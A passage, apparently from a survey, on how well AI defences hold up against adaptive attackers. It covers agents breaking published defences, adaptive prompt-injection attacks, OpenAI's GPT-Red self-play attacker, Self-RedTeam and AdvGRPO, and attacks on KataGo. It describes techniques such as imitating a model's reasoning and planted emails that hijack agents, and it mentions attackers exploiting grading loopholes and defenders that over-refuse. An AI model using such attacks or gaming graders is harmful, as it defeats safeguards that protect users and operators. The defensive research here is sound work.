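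### Can agents break published defences?

A harder task for an agent is to work out how somebody else's defence operates and write an attack that defeats it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this task with 75 defences that protect image classifiers from small changes to the pixels. Of these, 51 are real implementations, including researchers' own code, which the team found by filtering more than 600,000 papers. The other 24 come from a course and are deliberately easy to read. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, which it may alter only slightly. A defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

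| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025. They are the latest scores available but predate several generations of models.

Programming difficulties contributed a lot to the low scores on real code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form. For 22, it could compute how the output responds to small changes in the input, which most strong attacks need, and it broke 11. In the first version's tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so today's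 would probably score far higher even if their understanding of attacks had not improved.

*Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack three defences against prompt injection. The assistants read the defences' code, found hidden prompts and assumptions in it, and wrote attacks to exploit them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

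Developers usually test a new defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. This measures the average success rate of those attacks, whereas an attacker cares only about the best attack available. If a defence stops 99 of the 100 attacks in a collection, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the remaining attack can use it every time.

The collection is also likely to resemble the attacks that the developers considered when they built the defence, or even used to train it. High scores then show that the defence has learned to stop those attacks, but an attacker can use others.

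Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this effect in the test of twelve defences mentioned in the first section. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of attack was most likely to work. The first uses the target's internals. In the second, a language model proposes attacks and learns from the results by reinforcement learning. The third is a search that keeps a population of attack texts, uses a language model to suggest changes, and retains the most successful. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

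| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on existing attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
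| Uses a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The figure for Data Sentinel is the target's accuracy on the attacker's task after the attack had diverted it from the user's. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of the defence and 76% without it, so keeping the defence secret helped somewhat but still left little protection.

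The three defences in the row for trained models learned mainly from attacks prepared in advance, so their results don't show that adversarial training in general is ineffective. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that generates new attacks as the model changes has brought meaningful robustness. Howe and colleagues used a training loop of this kind.

The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to limit how much the attacks used. The experiment therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how much computing power that requires. A defence that makes an attack require a hundred times as much could fail this test and still deter most people. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

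The contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people attempted each scenario, so this doesn't show that a typical person beats the search attack. But a developer who had relied on the search attack alone would have missed that an attack was possible in about a third of the scenarios.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should now have to withstand at least the attacks that AI agents design. The case for this is strong because an agent can do much of the work of tailoring an attack to a defence, which used to require an expert. However, passing this test would only be evidence that the defence resists the agents used in it.

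### Agents on the defending side

Developers can use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a loop that investigates why attacks on coding agents succeed. Before each attack, the researching agent must state a hypothesis about the weakness and what evidence would refute it. For example, a target may accept someone's claim to own a file without checking it. The loop identified 117 such weaknesses. With one attempt per new test case, attacks based on these weaknesses succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 33% for the best rival method.

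The team then designed a repair for each family of weaknesses, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. On one benchmark, the repairs together cut attack success from 76% to 35%, while the best general-purpose filter left it at 49%, so knowing the cause of a failure helps in fixing it. However, the researchers tested the repairs by replaying the old attacks, the kind of fixed test that made the twelve defences look stronger than they were. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates itself from attacks it has missed and reports a detection rate of 94%, but that rate, too, was measured against known types of jailbreak, ten in all.

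*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HARD, a system in which a language model rewrites the instructions and rules around an agent each time an attack gets through, without retraining the agent. HARD cut the success rate of fixed attacks in the user's own request from 66% with no defence to 15%. Against an attacker that revised its prompts after each failure, it cut the rate only from 36% to 26.5%, compared to 30% for the best human-designed defence. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 scenarios, which would make HARD's lead over that defence three scenarios. HARD did better against attacks spread over several innocent-looking steps, with a success rate of 12% compared to 24%.

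Even the adaptive attacker may have been weak. It succeeded less often against the undefended agent than the fixed attacks did, although differences between the tasks may explain this.

The results also depend on which model does the repairs. In a test where the attacker had planted false information in the agent's memory, repairs by Claude Opus 4.6 cut attack success from 64% to 8%, and the agent completed more of its users' tasks than before. Repairs by GPT-5.5 cut attack success to 20%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 58% to 7%. An automated defender can lower the attack success rate by blocking almost everything, so a developer also has to measure the agent's usefulness.

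Developers can also train the target on the attacks that a model finds, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. For ordinary software, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well AI agents exploit flaws with how well they repair them. The agents were better at exploiting in some cases and at repairing in others, depending on the system and the type of flaw. A repair that stops the original attack may also fail against the next one.

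## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

If each repair works only until the next attack, a developer can make new attacks part of the training. In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model train at the same time, and each learns from the other's progress. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used to make its GPT-5.6 models resist prompt injection. OpenAI's results show large gains in both attack and defense, but it would take one more test to show which gain is larger.

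### One round of self-play

OpenAI turned ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code, into contests between two models. One round works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as one search result or the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, for example getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
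3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the reaction and revises. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't change, earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender carry on from there.
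6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the attack and finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

The defender has to finish the task, so it can't win by giving up whenever something looks suspicious. The validity check stops the attacker from winning by cheating, but some of OpenAI's attackers found loopholes in the grading. In one test the rules banned pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wins like that raise the attack success rate without exposing much of a weakness.

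The practice in step 3 helps the attacker a lot. OpenAI compared two attackers that made the same number of attempts. One made them separately, while the other made them in sequence and saw the result of each. The second attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Neither had been trained to attack, so the feedback alone made the difference.

In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found new kinds of attack and fell as the defender learned to resist them. OpenAI also saved copies of both models during training and tested the attackers against the defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, early or late, so their improvement was not limited to the defender they were training against. The defenders also improved, and became more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that was not being trained.

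### Why one defender is not enough

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. Reinforcement learning encourages this because an attacker gets more reward by repeating a successful attack than by exploring. The defender then practices against little else. The copy of Gopher used as an attacker had the same problem in 2022, when most of its questions came to contain the word "invisible".

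OpenAI's remedy was to use many defenders, each robust to different attacks. If no single style of attack beats them all, the attacker has to work out which kind it faces. To test this, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to the defender it was facing.

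Training against a defender that keeps learning also makes an attacker's tactics more varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender was learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

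In earlier work on red-teaming, OpenAI had already observed that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) approached this problem with a population of attackers and a measure of how much their attacks differ.

### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a trained attacker that OpenAI had put to practical use by December 2025. Its target was Atlas, a web browser in which a ChatGPT agent can click and type for the user. The attacker learned by reinforcement learning and tested draft attacks on a simulator, which returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over them.

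The attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company published examples but no success rates, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

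GPT-Red applied the same idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it to attack a range of past models up to and including GPT-5.5 itself. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning that turns a recent OpenAI base model into a product. OpenAI mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would still follow instructions and stay honest with its users.

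The main result comes from a copy of a public contest in which people had planted instructions for AI agents to find. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, which was an old model by then.

GPT-Red could practise on the target before submitting an attack, so the comparison doesn't measure skill alone. GPT-5.5 without attack training did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without practice, and much better when it could practise. So the gap between 13% and 84% comes partly from practice and partly from training. OpenAI cautions that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

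A smaller test better separates the effect of training from the effect of practice. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to extract private data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar pace on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. There were only ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker, but the result fits the view that a model trained to attack can do things its parent model can't.

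GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as part of its own reasoning. Other researchers independently found the same type at about the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe say this kind of overlap helps defenders.

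OpenAI says that GPT-Red can find working attacks against nearly every model it faced in training, up to GPT-5.5. The team describes the success rates only as "non-trivial", so most attempts may still fail.

### How GPT-5.6 did against GPT-Red

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Later tests covered two kinds of injection. In an indirect injection, the kind described so far, instructions are hidden in material the model reads. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the application developer's rules in their own message, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN.

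| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in settings held out of training | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-Red making new indirect attacks in the copied contest | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeed |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% succeed, against 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest, replayed | None succeed |
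| Strong indirect attacks and unfamiliar tasks, held out of training | GPT-5.6 resists more than 50%, and at best 89% |

The last row is much weaker than the others. For part of this test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back from training one set of tasks from each field, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

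GPT-5.6 fails more often here than it would against typical attacks because only the strongest were picked, and grading errors make a score of 100% impossible on some tests. Even so, a failure rate of at least 11% is more than two hundred times the 0.05% in the first row. The 0.05% covers one attacker making one kind of attack and is not a measure of GPT-5.6's general failure rate against prompt injection.

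The contest figure of under 4% is for GPT-5.6 alone. A real attacker would also have to get past filters and other outer protections, so OpenAI's choice to report this figure makes the model look easier to attack than it would be in practice. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 resisted attacks simply by doing less, and found that it kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

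The biggest gap is that GPT-Red had less training on attacks spread over several messages, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. OpenAI built jailbreak contests in which the attacker's score depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. But the project's published robustness tests of GPT-5.6 all concern prompt injection, so they are little evidence of whether self-play on this scale would also protect against jailbreaks.

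### An attacker one generation behind

The order of events matters here. OpenAI built an attacker from GPT-5.5, and it beat GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on that attacker's work, and GPT-5.6 resisted it. In the kind of table used earlier, with the attack-trained descendant of each model in the rows, the results look like this:

| Attacker (rows) / target (columns) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
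| GPT-Red, built from GPT-5.5 | **Finds attacks that work** | Succeeds far less often |
| An equivalent built from GPT-5.6 | No result | **No result** |

Self-attack success is on the diagonal, and OpenAI has reported only the first half of it. Write A for GPT-5.5 and B for GPT-5.6, and let s(X, Y) be the success of X's attacking descendant against Y. The change from one generation to the next is then:

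s(B, B) − s(A, A) = [s(B, B) − s(A, B)] − [s(A, A) − s(A, B)]

OpenAI's tests show that the second bracket, the gain in defence, is large. Measuring the first, the gain in attack, would require a new attacker built from GPT-5.6. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether attack or defence improved more between the two models.

The missing cell, where the new model attacks itself, can differ a lot from the cell above it, where an older model attacks the new one. With the same number of tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes broke itself, while its predecessors never broke it. Defence still gained overall in that case. The same may be true of GPT-5.6, but a low failure rate against an older attacker doesn't establish that.

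A second reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so some of its resistance probably comes from familiarity with that attacker's usual methods. As far as the Gemini researchers' results show, Argon was not trained on attacks from their older attackers, so the GPT-5.6 figures may overstate the target's resistance more than the Argon figures do.

OpenAI had used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to its announcement. GPT-5.5 had therefore been trained against an earlier attacker, yet GPT-Red still attacked it successfully. This suggests that a new attacker might also succeed against a model trained to resist the previous one. However, GPT-Red had more training compute than its forerunners and started from a newer model, and the published results don't separate the effects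 of these two differences.

OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. That seems plausible. But a release always comes just after the defender has been trained, so figures published at release will tend to show defence ahead. The same measurements taken a few months earlier, when GPT-Red was new and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best model, would have shown attack ahead.

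For users, the lag is a problem only if outsiders can get an attacker as good as the developer's next one. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so an outsider would have to train an attacker from an open model or get GPT-5.6 to help despite its refusals. If that takes longer than OpenAI's next round of training, each released model could stay ahead of the people attacking it, even if it would lose to the next attacker OpenAI trains from it.

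### What 0.05% means over many attempts

A failure rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

and an attacker needs nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance. A program can make that many quickly, so the low rate on its own would not stop someone persistent.

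The true figure could be lower or higher. OpenAI's 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in many settings, and some settings are probably harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded half the time in one setting out of a thousand and never in the rest, the average would still be 0.05%, but someone who made 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen setting would have only about a 0.1% chance of success. If they chose a different setting at random for each attempt, the chance would go back up to about 39%.

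The figure rises if the attacker learns from earlier attempts, as happened in the Gemini experiments. An attacker unlike GPT-Red might also start from a rate well above 0.05%, since GPT-5.6 never trained on that attacker's attacks. Monitoring lowers the figure, since a company can close the attacker's account long before the thousandth attempt.

By the same arithmetic, if the indirect attacks in the copied contest succeeded 4% of the time, the top of the reported range, only 17 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Each attempt takes more effort than the word suggests, because GPT-Red could practise on the target before submitting it. An outsider without a copy of the whole system would have fewer chances to practise.

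### Outside checks on GPT-Red

The figures for GPT-Red come from OpenAI, which built it. The Hacker News (2026), Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) relay the company's account without testing the system. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so an outside team would need its cooperation to repeat the main experiments.

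Outsiders can test GPT-5.6 itself, and FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks in it and found none. But GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks than with prompt injection, so that test doesn't confirm the prompt injection results. Researchers have also tried self-play on open models, in experiments that are far smaller but much easier to check.

### What happens if the game runs to its end

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that self-play could make a model safe. In their game, a judging model scores each exchange from −1 to +1. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. Harmful answers score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero.

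At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, no prompt gets a harmful answer. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score can't be below zero. If some prompt did get a harmful answer, the attacker could lower that score by sending the prompt every time, so the two sides wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt that exists, but a real attacker can switch only to prompts it can find. Training may therefore settle because the attacker has stopped finding new prompts that work, in which case the defender is safe only from that attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Also, an answer counts as safe if the judging model rates it that way, and the model's rating could be wrong.

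*MAGIC* (2026) trains two separate models and uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out gaps on prompts the attacker doesn't try, but only if training reaches the equilibrium.

Safety in this sense doesn't make a model useful. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that if every request in the game is malicious, a defender that refuses everything gets the best possible score. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports a related criticism from researchers at King's College London and elsewhere, who found that a model playing both roles can become consistent with itself without seriously testing itself.

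Liu and colleagues start half of the games from harmless requests so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything. The attacker rewrites these requests to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses. OpenAI gets a similar effect by requiring the defender to finish its task.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, a single model alternates between attacking and defending, and both roles update the same parameters. As attacker, the model reasons in private, then rewrites one of 26,000 seed requests to make it harder to judge correctly. As defender, it sees only the rewritten text. The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

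The attacker's success rate fell over the course of training. Since the same model was both attacker and defender throughout, this rate directly measures how often the model's attacks on itself succeeded. The fall suggests that defence gained more than attack, though tests with other attackers make this less clear.

| Model | Average improvement on fixed safety tests | PAIR's success, before and after | X-Teaming's success, before and after |
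|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 33% | 29.7%, then 14.8% | 88%, then 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40% | 30.5%, then 18.5% | 88%, then 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 45% | 21.8%, then 10.8% | 76%, then 66% |

PAIR, described earlier, uses an attacking model to refine a single prompt. X-Teaming uses strong models to plan an attack over a whole conversation, and it still succeeded at least 62% of the time against the trained defender. This is probably because the defender had practised only against single messages. GPT-Red's more limited training on attacks that span a conversation could leave GPT-5.6 with a similar weakness, but we can't check this from OpenAI's numbers.

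Larger models improved more on the fixed tests, but not on the adaptive attacks. The relative drop in PAIR's success rate was 50%, 39% and 51% for the smallest, middle and largest models, and X-Teaming's drop was biggest for the smallest model. Only the fixed tests, then, suggest that defence gains from scale when both sides train together, and that trend is only suggestive because it comes from three models in one family.

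Liu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed collection of attacks, to measure the benefit of training against an attacker that keeps changing. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against that defender and 37.2% against the self-play version. On DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play without a further stage of ordinary training took up to 48% more time.

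### Separate models for attack and defence

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two models instead of one. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between training the attacker and the defender, ten steps at a time. The attacker makes several attempts at each harmful request, and training reinforces the ones that did better than the group's average.

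"Self-red-teaming" can refer to any of three versions of a model, which are rarely compared. In the first stage, the researchers had each version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests from HarmBench.

| Version of Qwen2.5 14B | Success with one message | Success with up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 33% | 60% |
| With refusals removed | 25.5% | 55% |
| Trained to attack | 79.5% | 91% |

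The trained descendant was by far the strongest attacker, as we would expect. But the copy without refusals did slightly worse than the released model, so removing safeguards doesn't always make a model a better attacker. Perhaps the released model rarely refused this work, and removing its refusals did some damage.

Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, shows the opposite problem. As released, it succeeded on 0.5% of requests, largely because it recognised the task and held back, but after attack training it succeeded on 71%. A developer who used the released version to look for weaknesses would have found almost none.

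The table below compares defenders from the second stage with those from other methods. One of these methods, AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also trains two separate models, but its judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time. Every defender in the table is Qwen2.5 7B, and the figures are attack success rates.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
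|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

The methods with separate models did better than the one with a single model in both roles, which fits the criticism NeuronFeed reports. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for Self-RedTeam from the team behind AdvGame, a rival method. Liu and colleagues' own test on DAN gave 22.2% instead of 36.6%, which would put Self-RedTeam slightly ahead of AdvGRPO there. The methods also differ in their judges and learning rules, not only in the number of models.

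OpenAI hopes that stronger attackers will lead to stronger defenders. In the last two rows, replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice its size lowered the attacks' success rate on all four tests. Part of this drop may come from extra caution, since the defender's compliance with harmless requests that look harmful fell from 95.6% to 88.8% on one of two tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the attacker needs some training before the two models train together. When both models started without attack training, the defender improved faster and soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. But the defender learned less from those weak attacks, and it ended up more vulnerable on all four tests than a defender whose opponent had trained first.

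Even with the head start, the attacker gradually came to frame its requests in only a few ways, and two techniques meant to keep its wording varied didn't fix this. The researchers think this is why their defender did poorly on DAN, whose jailbreaks look different from those the defender had trained on. The attacker won less often at the end of training than at the start, but DAN's jailbreaks succeeded 24% of the time against the best defender the training produced.

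## Go programs that play above human level and lose to weak opponents

When an attacker stops winning at the end of self-play, either the defender has become robust or the attacker has stopped finding weaknesses that are still there. With language models it is hard to tell which, partly because the programs used as judges make mistakes and there is no single scale for skill. The board game Go avoids both problems because every game has a winner and a player's skill is how often they win. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

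The best Go programs learned by playing themselves and are far stronger than any person, which are both reasons to expect them to be robust. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), gives two more. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and a Go program doesn't have to give up ordinary skill to become robust, whereas a language model can become harder to attack by refusing legitimate requests.

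A Go program's win rate against itself doesn't measure its robustness. Both players have the same aim, so a program that plays itself wins half its games, however good or vulnerable it is. The diagonal of the attacker-target table, where each program plays itself, is therefore fixed at 50%, and finding a weakness requires a different opponent.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. With no search, the network played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits,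 it was much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker began as a random network and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first faced an early, weaker version of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version or one with more search whenever it won often enough.

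The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, although it won only about 1% of these games. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games against KataGo.

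So they repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and leads KataGo to surround it with a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate.

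| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, much as longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models. The last two rates each have a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is real. With ten million visits, though, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

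Even far more search doesn't remove the weakness. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let KataGo search again with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

### A beginner that beats the champion

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise bad at Go. Professionals would easily beat it, and a novice on the research team has beaten it. In more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

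This result shows a limit of the capability-gap curve, which predicts attack success from general capability and so implies that a beginner should almost never beat KataGo. The curve describes attackers that apply general skill to a target they have barely encountered, whereas this attacker had practised against KataGo for thousands of GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip). Enough practice against one opponent can evidently make up for a lack of general skill.

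People can use the cyclic attack too. An expert player on the team learned it from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Ordinary play gives an idea of how large that advantage is. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin received two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin needed those two stones to win a close match, while a weaker player with the right trick could give KataGo nine stones and still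 win. The comparison is rough because the two players faced different versions of KataGo.

The trained attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't practised on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while people using the cyclic attack have beaten both. The attacker kept predicting the replies KataGo would make, but these programs replied differently. A person who understands the attack can adjust to that.

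### Weaknesses that more training did remove

Greater skill did make KataGo more robust to simple attacks. Wang and colleagues wrote some by hand, including one that plays random moves around the edge of the board. A version of KataGo about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to this attack. The strongest version lost at most 45% of its games. With just four visits of search, both versions were hard to beat this way.

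The cyclic attack, by contrast, worked well against both of those versions but poorly against an even earlier one. That version didn't seem any better at recognizing the danger. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group. Better players stop making such moves, so in this case greater skill removed some accidental protection.

### Three defences

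Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making a Go program robust, and trained new attackers against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on cyclic-attack positions.

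The second defence alternated between training the target and training the attacker, for nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

The third used a different type of network. The Go programs known to fall for the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that this kept them from judging large loops correctly. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

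New attackers beat all three. The table gives their win rates at three levels of search by the target. The compute figures include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Target | New attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the target's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
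| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The 467% figure overstates how hard the transformer was to attack, because most of that compute went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability.

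The nine rounds of training gave the target some protection. An attacker trained separately, and only against the final target, won most games at low search but almost none at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker, which had about five times as much training, won often even against deep search.

This protection made KataGo a weaker player. The original version, which had no defence, won 66% of its games against the hardened version when both used the same amount of search. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the target to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks would help the defender more than more efficient training would.

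With at least 16 visits of search, each target usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all earlier attackers. Each new attacker also did well against earlier targets. A measurement taken right after a round of defence would have shown the target ahead, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 have the same timing problem.

### Has any defence held?

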